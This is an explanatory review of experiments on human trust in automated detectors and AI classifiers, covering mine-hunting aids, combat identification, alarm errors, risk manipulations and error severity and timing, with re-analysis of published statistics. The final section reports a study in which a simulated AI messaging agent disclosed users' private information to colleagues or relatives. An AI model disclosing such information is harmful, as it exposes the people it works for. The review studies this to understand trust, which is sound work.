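Telling participants the aid's false-alarm rate may have had a more useful effect on their behaviour. Participants who weren't told the rate reported mines more readily when it was high. Their response bias, where a lower number means greater readiness to report a mine, averaged 1.01 when the rate was high and 1.12 when it was low. Those who were told averaged 1.09 and 1.12, which did not differ significantly.

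The paper calls this measure β, for which 1 is neutral, but gives the formula for the criterion c, for which 0 is neutral, so it is unclear whether participants were nearly unbiased or quite reluctant to report mines. The change is in the same direction whichever measure was used.

Knocton and colleagues attribute the change to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated aid. They consider the change undesirable because mines were equally common in both blocks, but the uninformed participants had no way to know that. They saw rectangles on 57 images in one block and 45 in the other, and could reasonably have thought that the block with 57 contained more mines. Informed participants knew that the aid's setting had changed.

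Some arithmetic shows what a good user would have done. Suppose she is right on 84% of images when working alone, has no bias, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. At the low setting, a rectangle multiplies the odds of a mine by

0.78 / 0.12 = 6.5

and at the high setting by

0.90 / 0.24 = 3.75

When the detector stays silent, the odds of a mine fall by a factor of 4 at the low setting and 7.6 at the high one. If the user weighs each of the detector's verdicts correctly, her overall criterion barely moves between settings, from 0.02 to −0.03. If she uses the same weights at both settings, midway between the best weights for each, it moves by about 0.27 towards reporting mines.

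The informed participants' bias could therefore have stayed steady because they gave alarms less weight when more of them were false. It would also have stayed steady if they had ignored the aid. Distinguishing these explanations requires comparing participants' cutoffs after an alarm with their cutoffs after silence, as Meyer and Kuchar do when they measure trust, but the published averages combine both cases.

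### Detection with and without the aid

Participants were right on 70% of images in their first unaided block and 84% in their second, apparently because they improved with practice. With the aid, they were right on 81% of images at the low false-alarm rate and 82% at the high one. Their sensitivity and their confidence in their ability to find mines were both significantly lower with the aid at the high false-alarm rate than in the second unaided block.

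This does not show that the higher false-alarm rate caused the harm. Sensitivity did not differ significantly between the two aided blocks, and the percentage of correct answers was slightly higher at the higher false-alarm rate. The aided blocks were also twice as long as the unaided ones, so participants may have tired.

More strikingly, the participants gained little from the aid. The good user described above would have been right on 90% of images at either setting, but the participants averaged slightly below the aid's own 83%. Knocton and colleagues suspect that people who had lost confidence in themselves relied on the high-rate aid and stopped examining the images properly.

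Telling participants the false-alarm rate didn't significantly improve their sensitivity or confidence. Experienced sonar operators might make better use of the information because, like other professional users of detectors, they would recognise more of the aid's errors than novices, who can easily mistake a false alarm for a hit.

### Combat identification

Experiments on combat identification, which helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side, provide better evidence that disclosure can improve the use of a detector. In one kind of system, a device on a soldier's rifle signals a target, and a transponder worn by a friendly soldier replies. Enemies and civilians don't carry transponders. Motherboard's *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* points out that the systems therefore often leave soldiers facing unknown targets. An "unknown" could even be a friend whose transponder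 has failed.

How readily a soldier should shoot at an unknown target depends on the probability p that it is an enemy. If the two possible mistakes cost the same, what the soldier sees must favour "enemy" over "friend" by a ratio of at least

(1 − p) / p

This ratio is 0.5 if two-thirds of unknowns are enemies and 0.25 if 80% are. When shooting a friend is worse than sparing an enemy, both values rise by the same factor, so the second is still half the first. Researchers can therefore measure reliance by how far people shift their response bias as the device's reliability changes.

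Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) concluded that people who knew the device's reliability relied on it more appropriately, because the response bias of the informed half of their 24 participants followed the reliability more closely. In *Beyond identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) compared different formats for showing reliability information on the device's display. The format affected how appropriately people relied on the device, so designers can't assume that all displays of a correct figure will work equally well.

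These experiments test calibration more directly than the mine study. When reliability changed, people needed to change their behaviour, and the researchers could see whether informed people did so. In the mine study, overall reliability never changed, and participants could not work out from the false-alarm rate alone how likely an alarm was to be correct. Knocton and colleagues recommend that future studies look at disclosing this probability, called the positive predictive value.

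Research on a different rifle aid seems at first to contradict the mine results. This simulated aid draws yellow boxes around possible targets in the soldier's sight, and the researchers can bias it to detect friendly soldiers more readily than enemies. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that people who knew about the bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. In the mine study, informed participants were less affected by the aid's bias than uninformed ones.

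Both responses can be sensible. Suppose the rifle aid draws a box around 90% of friends and 60% of enemies. A box then multiplies the odds that the target is a friend by 1.5, but only users who know about the bias can use this information. In the mine task, users who know that the aid raises alarms readily have reason to give each alarm less weight.

Hollands also reported that people detected targets much better with the rifle aid than without it, whichever way it was biased. Differences between the tasks may explain why the mine detector helped less. The rifle aid's users had to find moving targets on screens all around them, and a box could show them where to look. The mine hunters had a single still image in front of them and could take their time.

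## Experiments that raise the cost of an error

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. In the fake-website experiment, researchers charged some shoppers $10 per error and others $1. Trust barely differed between the two groups, but an extra $9 loss in a game is only a small threat. Other researchers have tried to make mistakes matter more by using longer sessions, alarming cover stories, simulated missiles and virtual falls.

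Under the cost rule, raising only the cost of a miss lowers the threshold for acting on an alarm. If the costs of both errors rise by the same factor, the threshold doesn't change, but checking is worthwhile over a wider range of threat probabilities. For example, if a check costs 1 unit and either error costs 5, the user should check when the probability of a threat is between 20% and 80%. If either error costs 50, the range is 2% to 98%.

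A user who checks more when the stakes are higher may therefore trust the detector as much as before. A lower trust rating would be better evidence that stakes affect trust itself.

### Trust as a link between errors and behaviour

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss and colleagues, 2017), 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a signalling system. Each person used two systems, one that was right 90% of the time and one that was right 60%. Some people had systems prone to false alarms, and others had systems prone to misses. To create risk, the researchers told only half of the participants that poor performance would make the session longer, without extra pay.

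The researchers wanted to know whether trust is a mediator, which means a link in the chain from a detector's errors to a user's behaviour. Mediation analysis splits the total effect of, say, the false-alarm rate on compliance into two parts:

total effect = direct effect + a × b

Here a is the effect of the false-alarm rate on trust, and b is the effect of trust on compliance among people who face the same false-alarm rate. If a × b is close to zero, trust may change along with behaviour but does not explain it.

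The 2010 chemical-plant experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey shows how this works. People's estimates of how often the alarms were right correlated at 0.30 with their trust and 0.65 with their response rates, and trust correlated at 0.35 with response rates. On a standardised scale, a is 0.30 and

b = (0.35 − 0.30 × 0.65) / (1 − 0.30²) ≈ 0.17

The effect through trust is therefore 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05, which is roughly 8% of the total effect of 0.65.

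Earlier researchers had attributed compliance to trust in a system's alarms and reliance to trust in its silence. Chancey and colleagues proposed that trust guides behaviour only when users face an obvious choice and have something to lose. An alarm interrupts the pilot, who must either respond or carry on flying. When the system is silent, the pilot can carry on without deciding to rely on it. On this account, false alarms reduce compliance by lowering trust, but misses reduce reliance in some other way.

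### What the flight data support

The false-alarm rate affected compliance but not reliance, and the miss rate affected reliance but not compliance, as theory predicts. Other researchers have found that these effects are less separate. In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (2014), Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler report that people relied less on the detector's silence when more of its alarms were false, although their estimates of its accuracy did not show the same effect. They concluded that compliance and reliance are separate but related forms of trust, whereas Chancey and colleagues concluded that the two behaviours do not reflect two types of trust.

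Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, but a Bayesian analysis favoured the view that it did not mediate the effect of misses on reliance. A Bayesian analysis can provide evidence that an effect is absent, which a non-significant result in an ordinary test can't. Both findings support the theory.

The participants also rated three aspects of trust that Lee and See distinguish: performance (how well the system works), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). In the high-risk group, false alarms affected compliance by changing trust in the system's purpose, and affected reliance by changing trust in its process. Neither of these indirect effects was significant in the low-risk group. Chancey's dissertation on the same 88 people, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), reports that trust ratings were higher for the more reliable systems.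 It also reports that false alarms first affected people's view of the system's performance, then the other aspects of trust, and finally behaviour.

The theory does not easily explain how false alarms affected reliance. If people have no obvious choice when the detector is silent, trust should have little influence on what they do then. Yet in the high-risk group, false alarms influenced reliance through trust, even though the false-alarm rate had no overall effect on reliance. Such an indirect effect can be real if another effect cancels it out, but the theory gives no obvious reason to expect that.

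The claim about risk is the weakest part. A path that is significant in one group and not in another may still be about equally strong in both. Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues (2019), in *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust*, describe the attempt to show that risk changed the effect of error type on trust as unsuccessful. If the groups were evenly split, only 22 people had each combination of risk level and error type. Even a simple correlation of 0.4 would not be significant in a group that small. There are also twelve possible paths for false alarms alone, from three aspects of trust, two behaviours and two risk levels. Twelve independent tests at the usual 5% level have a 46% chance of at least one false positive.

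The researchers also did not assign trust at random. They controlled the error rate and the risk, but people who came to trust the system may have differed from the others in ways that also affected compliance, such as how busy they were with flying. The link between usefulness and trust in the fake-website study has the same problem.

In experiments with lower stakes, trust has mostly been a poor mediator. Bustamante (2009) found little mediation in an experiment that did not manipulate risk, and Chancey's master's thesis, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response* (2013), warned against assuming that trust is the main mediator. Wiczorek and Manzey's result is harder to explain by a lack of risk. Their participants could earn a bonus of up to €8 on top of a basic €7, and losing that bonus is arguably as bad as spending some extra time in a laboratory. However,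 the participants could not check an alarm, and they rated their trust on a single line that seems to have measured predictability.

The cost rule, which sets a 50% threshold for this task, explains participants' behaviour fairly well without reference to trust. People responded to more than 90% of alarms when 70% or 90% of them were true, and the response rate rose sharply between the groups with 50% and 70% true alarms. They underestimated the reliability of the two best systems, but the cost rule only requires people to know whether an alarm is more likely to be true than false.

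### Why laboratory users are seldom vulnerable

A researcher can't ethically expose participants to a real mine or a real intruder, so most experiments on risk use a substitute, the simplest of which is a story. Perkins and colleagues (2010) told people about driving hazards on a route, and people relied less on a route-planning aid when the hazards were greater. In a military navigation task, Lyons and Stokes (2012) gave people advice from both a machine and a person and varied the likelihood of an attack. People favoured the machine's advice more when the risk was high. But in the high-risk condition, the human adviser always recommended a route that conflicted with the record of past attacks and gave no reason, so people had grounds to doubt the adviser regardless of the risk.

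Longer sessions and lost bonuses inconvenience participants but don't endanger them. This matters because Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability. A participant with nothing to lose may follow a detector she distrusts because it's the quickest way to finish.

In a 2023 experiment, Hoesterey and Onnasch used virtual reality to try to create a more personal risk. Participants worked at a transmitter on another planet. A capsule carried them to a fault, and they walked out along a ramp to repair it. Some atmospheric conditions damaged the ramp, so they first had to diagnose the atmosphere and, if necessary, apply a protective coating. If they made a mistake and did not get back to the capsule quickly, the ramp broke and they fell for a second and a half before the scene faded to white. The ramp was half a metre above the ground in half of the trials and 70 metres up in the rest.

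Of the 65 people in the analysis, 34 had an aid that gave a complete diagnosis and named the coating. The other 31 had an aid that only detected a problem and narrowed down the possible causes, so they had to take readings themselves. Both aids were always right. The researchers told participants that their aid was very reliable but that they should always verify its diagnosis.

### Ratings stayed level while checking increased

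Participants found the high ramp clearly riskier, although the difference shrank as they got used to it. Their trust ratings did not differ between the two heights, either on a questionnaire or on a scale from 0% to 100%. Trust rose during the session, as expected with an aid that never failed. At first, people with the full diagnosis trusted their aid less than the others did, but by the end the two groups' trust was about equal.

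People with the full diagnosis checked it more when they were 70 metres up, taking more of the readings needed to verify it. They also spent longer on each trial, 42.6 seconds compared with 38.7 near the ground. People with the partial aid, who needed the readings anyway, took about the same number at both heights. This makes it unlikely that fear simply slowed everyone down.

Near the ground, people with the full diagnosis also checked less and less as the session went on, while at 70 metres the decline was much smaller. The cost rule can produce this pattern with the same belief about the aid at both heights. Suppose a user estimates the chance of an error after n correct diagnoses in a row as

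1 / (n + 2)

which is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened. Say that a check costs her 1 unit of effort, a fall from half a metre feels like a loss of 10, and a fall from 70 metres feels like a loss of 100. Near the ground, checking is worthwhile while the chance of an error is above 10%, so she stops after eight correct diagnoses. At 70 metres it is worthwhile above 1%, and after all 32 trials she still puts the chance at about 3%. She should therefore go on checking at 70 metres throughout the experiment.

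People with the full diagnosis took fewer readings than the other group even at 70 metres, although Hoesterey and Onnasch had expected height to remove this difference. The researchers conclude that experiments without risk may overestimate how far people stop checking highly automated systems in real life.

The experiment excluded three participants who never verified the aid, so its sample slightly overstates how much people check. Those three may have been the most trusting people in the study, or the least interested. The aid also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a false alarm or a miss damages trust more when the user might fall.

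### The same payoffs with a more serious story

A story can change behaviour even when the payoffs are identical. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2016) showed 72 Israeli students a blurred image of nine digits for one second and asked whether it contained a 3. After seeing an automated aid's result, students could give up two points to view the image for another three seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worth taking if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than ten percentage points.

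Half of the students heard that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which gave red and green signals. The others heard that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which used two shades of blue. In each group, the system was prone to false alarms for some students, prone to misses for others, and neutral for the rest.

| Aid | Alarms that are right | All-clears that are right | All verdicts that are right |
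|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to false alarms | 60% | 80% | 65% |
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Prone to misses | 80% | 60% | 65% |

Students took more second looks in the cancer version. Almost the whole increase came from students whose aid was prone to false alarms, who rechecked both its alarms and its all-clears. Second looks did not increase with the miss-prone or neutral aid. If students had added the harm of a missed cancer to the points they could lose, which would fit the cost rule, they should have become especially wary of the miss-prone aid's all-clears, because 40% of the images it cleared contained the target.

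Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that only users of false-alarm-prone systems are sensitive to risk. If the students were evenly divided, there were 12 for each combination of story and aid, so the pattern could easily be due to chance. The two versions also differed in more than risk. One used red and green signals from an "alarm system", which may attract more attention than the shades of blue used in the other.

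Even with the neutral aid, students in both versions rechecked all-clears more often than alarms. The researchers suspect that people particularly dislike missing something. A simpler possibility is that a student who glimpses the 3 knows it is there, while one who doesn't see it in a single second can't be sure it is absent.

### Fighter pilots who distrusted a sensor but kept it on

Professional users give a clearer example of behaviour that depends on more than trust. In *Effect of False Alarm Rate on Pilot Use and Trust of Automation* (1998), Cafarelli and Hansman tested US Air Force F-16 pilots in a realistic simulator. The pilots flew combat and non-combat missions with a sensor that warned of incoming missiles, with two levels of automation and three false-alarm rates. The work was also Cafarelli's master's thesis at MIT, and the Air Force office responsible for missile-warning systems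 funded it.

As false alarms became more frequent, pilots trusted the sensor less and preferred the lower level of automation. But even pilots with little trust in it preferred some automation to none. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this preference to the benefits and drawbacks of using the sensor and to the extreme difficulty and danger of the task.

The cost rule makes the pilots' choice easy to understand. If failing to react to a real missile is 1,000 times as bad as reacting to a false alarm, a pilot should react whenever the chance of a missile is above about 0.1%. A sensor could therefore raise hundreds of false alarms for each real missile and still be worth having. The pilots could give such a sensor a low trust rating and leave it switched on without contradicting themselves.

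False alarms still did harm. As the false-alarm rate rose, more missiles hit the aircraft and pilots reacted more slowly to alerts, although each increase seemed to slow them less at higher rates. They may have been slower because they were checking the alerts, which is sensible when there is time but dangerous when a missile is approaching. The higher level of automation improved survival in the scenarios tested, so pilots who chose the lower level because of false alarms may have given up some protection. This would be disuse, at least if the benefit held at the highest false-alarm rate.

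Cafarelli and Hansman focused mainly on the false-alarm rate, so their results show how trust and use can diverge when the stakes are high, but not that high stakes caused the loss of trust. The pilots could also have preferred some automation in a harmless task, simply because it reduced their workload.

### Five experiments on errors that matter more

The easiest way to make one kind of error more important than another is through instructions. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes five online experiments, two of which used such instructions. The work was done for Sandia National Laboratories with funding from the US Department of Energy. Participants looked for a perfect T among similar shapes with off-centre crossbars. Each saw 120 images, 60% of which contained a T. In four of the experiments, a mock machine-learning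 model drew a box around any T it supposedly detected.

| Experiment | People analysed | What varied | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Nothing; people worked without the model | People classified 80% of images correctly |
| 2 | 208 | Model accuracy, from 50% to 95% | People's accuracy rose from 87% to 97% |
| 3 | 587 | Mix of false alarms and misses | People corrected false alarms more often than misses |
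| 4 | 303 | Which images the instructions called most important | People found more missed Ts when images without a T mattered most |
| 5 | 300 | Which model errors the instructions warned about | Warnings about one type of error did not help people catch it |

A more accurate model made people more accurate overall but less likely to notice some of its mistakes. In the second experiment, nearly everyone spotted false alarms when the model was right half the time, since they only had to look at the letter in the box. People overlooked significantly more false alarms with the 95% model. Only 2 of its 72 boxes were in images without a T, compared with 20 of 72 for the 50% model, so checking a box was much less likely to reveal a false alarm.

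Ts that the model missed were harder to find at every level of accuracy, because people had to search the whole image. Unaided people in the first experiment found about 74% of all Ts. People in the second experiment found a smaller share of the Ts that the model missed, even though they were workers with a record of high-quality work. The first experiment had no such requirement and excluded 21 of its 58 participants for poor or random answers.

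The mix of errors affected vigilance too. People corrected 89% of a 90% accurate model's false alarms when it made eight false alarms and four misses, but only 50% when it made four false alarms and eight misses. The correction rate for misses also fell, from 44% to 26%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Seeing a few obvious mistakes seems to keep people checking.

### Importance without consequences

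Matzen and colleagues added a final screen of instructions to the fourth experiment. Some people read that images with a T were the most important to classify correctly, others that images without one were, and the rest that all images were important. In the fifth experiment, people were also instructed to look out for the model's misses, its false alarms or both. The table shows how many of the model's errors people corrected, averaged over models with 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy.

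| Instruction | False alarms corrected | Misses corrected |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 4: classify images correctly** | | |
| All images matter | 43% | 26% |
| Images with a T matter most | 49% | 31% |
| Images without a T matter most | 57% | 42% |
| **Experiment 5: watch for model errors** | | |
| Watch for both types of error | 59% | 37% |
| Watch for misses | 43% | 31% |
| Watch for false alarms | 47% | 29% |

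These results do not follow the cost rule. If images without a T matter most, the worst mistake is to report a T that isn't there, so people should inspect the boxes closely and demand more evidence before they answer "present". But the only significant improvement in the fourth experiment was that people found more of the Ts without a box. Matzen and colleagues think people took "images without a T" to mean images without a box, and searched those more thoroughly.

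Warnings about a particular error were no more successful. People warned about both types of error corrected more false alarms than people warned only about misses. They also corrected more errors of both types than people in the fourth experiment who were told only that all images mattered. A general reminder that the model makes mistakes may therefore help a little. Kunar and Watson (2023) found something similar with computer aids for detecting cancer. A mild warning about relying on the aid had little effect, but telling people not to use its cues at all improved their performance when the cues were wrong.

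The results were weak partly because mistakes had no consequences. Participants received $2 for finishing, whatever their score, and got no feedback. For someone who wants the $2 quickly, the best strategy is to answer "present" whenever there is a box and "absent" whenever there isn't. This strategy is right more often than the model, because in a third of its errors the model boxed the wrong letter in an image that did contain a T.

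| Model accuracy | Copying the model | Experiment 2 | Experiment 4 | Experiment 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80% | 91% | 83–86% | 80–84% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% | 86–87% | 88–89% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 92% | 91–94% |

In the second experiment, the experienced workers clearly did better than they would have by copying the model. In the fourth and fifth, people with an 80% or 90% accurate model did about as well as if they had copied it. Some probably were copying it, so telling them which images were important could have only a limited effect.

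Matzen and colleagues did not measure trust, and they point out that without risk, following the model more often is not evidence of trusting it more. They suggest paying people for each model error they find. This would test the cost rule much better than an instruction would, especially if finding a missed T paid a different amount from finding a false alarm.

### Trust ratings at higher stakes

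There is little evidence so far that higher stakes lower people's trust in a detector. Shoppers who thought errors were more costly trusted their tool very slightly less, and the virtual fall had no effect on trust ratings. The flight experiment suggests that risk instead strengthens the link between trust and behaviour, without necessarily changing the level of trust.

Sato, Yamani and colleagues (2019), in *Automation trust increases under high-workload multitasking scenarios involving risk*, told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This did not affect trust overall, but when the workload was heavy, the group at risk trusted the automation more than the other group did. The effect was small, even though the two groups clearly differed in how much risk they perceived. People with too much to do and something to lose need more help, and they may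 have expressed that need as trust.

Some ways of making errors more serious also change how difficult detection is. Zhao and colleagues planned a study with 80 drivers in which straight roads would represent low risk and winding roads high risk, with false alarms and misses on both. They predicted that errors would damage trust less on the winding roads, because drivers would expect less of the automation there. The difficulty of the road alone could produce that result, since drivers may forgive a missed obstacle on a bend because they think anyone could have missed it.

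## One false alarm: how its severity and timing affect trust

Even within one task, false alarms can range from harmless to disastrous. Users may also react more strongly to a recent mistake than to an earlier one. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of both severity and timing with a simulated image classifier that made at most one mistake.

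The researchers analysed answers from 364 people recruited online. About half imagined being military operators who decide what on a battlefield to report for further investigation. The rest imagined moderating social media for 13- to 17-year-olds. Participants read that the AI classifier "may not be perfect" and then saw 14 images, each with the classifier's label, such as "cruise ship". They said whether they agreed with each label and then learned the correct answer.

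About a quarter of the participants saw no mistakes. The others saw one mistake, either severe or mild, on the first image, the last, or a random one in between, so for them the classifier was right on 13 of 14 images (93%). Two roles, two levels of severity and four timings, counting no mistake as one, made 16 groups of about 23 people. After the last image, everyone rated their trust in the classifier by answering 12 questions on a five-point scale.

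### Choosing severe and mild errors

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2024) gave examples of severe and mild errors in their plan for the study, *Examining Trust Erosion in Human-AI Collaboration*. In the military role, mistaking a cruise ship for an enemy warship would be severe, and mistaking a baseball field for a frozen lake would be mild. On social media, deleting a post about how to use an adrenaline injector would be severe, and deleting a joke would be mild. Mistaking a baseball field for a frozen lake is not really a false alarm, because neither is a threat. If the experiment used mild errors like this one, it partly compared false alarms with harmless mislabelling.

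To check which errors people considered severe, the researchers showed 117 raters 30 images with possible false alarms. Each rater called an error either "highly severe", which scored 1, or "not severe", which scored −1. If a share s of the raters chose "highly severe", the average score was

s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1

An error that 75% of raters considered severe would score 0.5. The researchers classed errors with positive averages as severe, those with negative averages as mild and those near zero as neutral. For each role they selected 14 images: four severe, four mild and six neutral.

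This score measures how far raters agreed, which isn't quite the same as how severe the error was. An error scores 1 if everyone thinks it just bad enough to count as severe, but only 0.2 if 60% think it catastrophic and 40% think it trivial. The paper does not give the scores of individual images, so it's hard to tell how much the severe and mild errors differed. The original plan was a five-point severity scale, which would have been more informative.

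The raters did not judge how obvious each error was either. People may lose more trust when a detector fails at something easy, so severe errors could have reduced trust more partly because they looked more obvious. One participant complained that the classifier's mistake could have led to deaths and that "a human would not have made that mistake".

The example feedback in the paper describes the error as "a very minor misclassification". If the real feedback also described each error's severity, some participants may have taken the researchers' word for how much the mistake mattered.

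### Severe errors lowered trust and mild ones hardly did

The table shows average trust for both roles combined.

| | No error | Error first | Error at random | Error last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 3.40 | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 |
| **Mild** | 3.26 | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 |
| **Mild minus severe** | −0.14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

Freel and colleagues report an average of 3.03 in the severe groups and 3.27 in the mild ones. These averages include people who saw no error, so severity could not have affected them. Without those people, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27, and the gap grows from 0.24 to 0.35. The two no-error groups differed by 0.14 even though they had the same experience of the classifier, which gives some idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

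A mild false alarm made almost no difference to trust, whenever it came. A severe one lowered trust by 0.35 points when it came first and by 0.61 when it came last, compared with the average of 3.33 among people who saw no error. The larger drop is about one standard deviation.

The 2024 plan predicted that severe errors would reduce trust whenever they came, and they roughly did. It also predicted that mild errors would reduce trust more at the end than at the beginning, but the results show no sign of that. The results are also evidence against an idea from earlier research on robots that any noticeable error damages trust by about the same amount.

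### Checking the size of the severity effect

The paper gives severity an effect size of 0.04, measured as partial eta squared. This is the share of the variation in trust that severity explains once the variation due to the other factors has been set aside. It can be calculated from the F value, the test statistic, and its two degrees of freedom, here 1 and 348:

partial eta squared = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂) = 4.28 / (4.28 + 348) ≈ 0.012

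By this calculation, severity explains about 1% of the variation, not the printed 4%. But the printed averages support the 4% figure. A difference of 0.24 between two halves of the sample, with a standard deviation of about 0.61 within groups, gives an effect size of about 0.04 and an F value of about 14. The printed F value and averages therefore can't both describe the same comparison.

A common software default probably explains the mismatch. Under it, the test labelled "severity" compares severe with mild errors only within a reference category, which here was probably people in the military role who saw the error first. The printed F value for the intercept, which tests whether an average differs from zero, fits this explanation. It is 527, close to the 524 or so that a single group of 23 people with an average trust of 2.9 would give, whereas all 364 participants would give about 9,800.

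If this is right, the evidence for an overall effect of severity is stronger than the F value suggests, and 0.04 is roughly correct. The paper's finding of no significant main effect of role would be less informative than it looks, because that test would have compared the roles only for severe errors that came first.

The reported interaction between severity and timing (p = 0.005) has a different weakness, because the analysis included groups that saw no error. Severity can't affect those groups, so if it affects the other groups, including them creates an interaction even when the timing of the error doesn't matter. When Freel and colleagues left the no-error groups out, the interaction weakened to p = 0.08, while severity (p = 0.043) and timing (p = 0.047) remained barely significant. The same software setting may also have affected these tests.

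### Was the military role different?

After correcting for multiple comparisons, the researchers found significant differences only in the military role. People who saw a severe error last trusted the classifier 0.74 to 0.91 points less than five other military groups did, each of which had seen either a mild error or none. The researchers found no significant difference between people who saw a severe error last and those who saw one earlier, which is the comparison needed to show that timing matters.

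The evidence that timing matters therefore comes mostly from the averages for both roles combined. Trust was 0.26 points lower when the severe error came last than when it came first, and 0.33 lower than when it came at random. With about 45 people per average, a difference of 0.25 would only just be significant before any correction, so the evidence that a late error reduces trust more is little more than suggestive.

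Freel and colleagues conclude that people were less forgiving of severe late errors in the military role than in the social-media role. Compared with seeing no error, a severe last error lowered trust by 0.85 points in the military role (p = 0.0003) and by 0.55 in the social-media role (p = 0.34). The second p-value is high because of the very strict Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, here the 120 possible pairs of 16 groups. Without the correction, it would be about 0.003.

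The two drops differ by 0.30 points, which could easily be chance in groups of 23. A direct test found no sign that severity and timing combined differently in the two roles (p = 0.58). So the experiment gives little reason to think the military setting made people react differently.

Participants' written comments fit the researchers' conclusion better. Those in the military role mentioned severe consequences more often, while some social-media moderators said they had forgiven an early mistake once the classifier started getting everything right. But the roles don't clearly separate high stakes from low stakes, since deleting instructions for an adrenaline injector could also kill someone. The danger was also imaginary in both roles, and everyone received the same hourly pay.

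### Why a late error might count for more

If a classifier's accuracy is constant, the order of its successes and failures is irrelevant. Under Laplace's rule of succession, someone who has seen one error in 14 images should put the chance of another error on the next image at

(1 + 1) / (14 + 2) = 12.5%

whether the error came first or last. A late error deserves extra weight only if the classifier may have got worse, perhaps because a camera has been damaged or the enemy has changed its camouflage. Participants who saw 14 unrelated pictures in a few minutes had little reason to suspect this.

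Another possible explanation is memory. In a 2024 experiment reported in *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm fetching furniture parts. Everyone saw the same two successes, two partial successes and two failures, but the failures came first, in the middle or last. Participants then did a short memory puzzle before giving their final ratings.

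| | Failures first | Failures in the middle | Failures last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence, average of ratings after each video (1–7) | 3.46 | 3.73 | 3.61 |
| Competence, same kind of question at the end (1–7) | 3.44 | 3.56 | 2.18 |
| Trust at the end (1–7) | 3.68 | 3.65 | 2.59 |

The ratings after each video did not differ significantly between the orders, but people who saw the failures last gave clearly lower ratings at the end. Luebbers and colleagues suggest collecting ratings throughout an experiment and averaging them to avoid this bias. That would work for judging performance, but not for measuring trust. Each earlier question asked only about the video people had just watched, so the order had little chance to affect the answers. Those answers don't measure what someone thinks of the robot after seeing it fail twice in a row, which probably determines whether they use it again.

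Freel and colleagues also measured trust only at the end. People who saw the detector misclassify the last image answered the questionnaire soon afterwards, while those who saw it misclassify the first image had since watched 13 correct classifications. The results can't show whether the difference would have lasted an hour, or how trust recovers over a longer series of trials.

They also cannot show whether people would have used the classifier less, because no images followed the last error. A 2025 student-conference abstract published by the Berlin University Alliance reports that people rated an AI adviser as more trustworthy after an early error than after a late one, but gave its advice about the same weight in both cases. *When Algorithms Err* (2023), a laboratory study of reliance on algorithms, found that the timing of an error no longer had a significant effect when users had more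 control over how to use the predictions.

However, Freel and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Rossi and others of a robot in an emergency scenario, in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end. Early errors may matter more when people have to decide quickly whether to depend on a machine at all.

### Accuracy, consequences and the trust questionnaire

Someone who sees one mistake in 14 should estimate the same error rate however severe the mistake is, whether the classifier mislabelled a baseball field or a cruise ship. But the trust questionnaire covered more than accuracy, and three of its 12 items were about whether using the classifier was risky, called for caution or could have negative consequences.

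Suppose a severe error moved each of these three answers by one point and left the other nine unchanged. If all the items counted equally, and agreeing that the classifier was risky lowered the score, average trust would fall by 3/12, or 0.25 points. The measured gap between severe and mild errors was 0.35, so most of it could come from people rating the classifier as riskier after a dangerous mistake. Separate scores for the risk and competence items would help settle this, but the paper reports only the total.

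Lower trust of this kind can still be sensible. If firing on a cruise ship is nine times as bad as letting a warship pass, an operator who follows the cost rule should be at least 90% sure before firing. An operator who had not thought about cruise ships learns from the error how bad a false alarm can be, even if the classifier is as accurate as she believed.

Misses raise the same issue, but Freel and colleagues left them for future work. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) reports three experiments in which people judged a simulated AI that highlighted anyone it detected near railway tracks. In the first experiment, 33 participants viewed 48 sequences of ten images and rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job in each sequence. A video had told them that the AI's only job was to detect people and that it could not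 assess danger.

Müller varied how many images an error affected, how many people were present and how hard the missed person was to see, but people's position relative to the tracks affected ratings most. A detector that misses someone on the tracks is no worse at detecting people than one that misses an equally visible person on a platform, so participants seem to have judged the AI partly on something outside its task. They rated performance, not trust, but their ratings suggest that people find it hard to separate a detector's accuracy from the harm its errors could do, even when asked only about performance.

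### When a detector missed a private disclosure

A privacy study also provides evidence about misses and trust. In *Autonomy Matters* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had 450 people use an AI agent that wrote messages for them in a simulated chat with colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, each person listed three things they would not want the others to know, such as trouble paying off a credit card. For 150 of them, the agent could use this information freely, and it disclosed at least one private item about each person.

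A detector checked each message and was supposed to alert the user if it contained private information. It flagged 316 of the 377 messages that did, a hit rate of 84%, and raised 3 false alarms on the other 1,873. Zhang and colleagues then compared 56 people for whom it missed at least one disclosure with 92 for whom it caught them all. Those with a miss rated their trust in the agent 0.58 points lower on a seven-point scale (p = 0.012).

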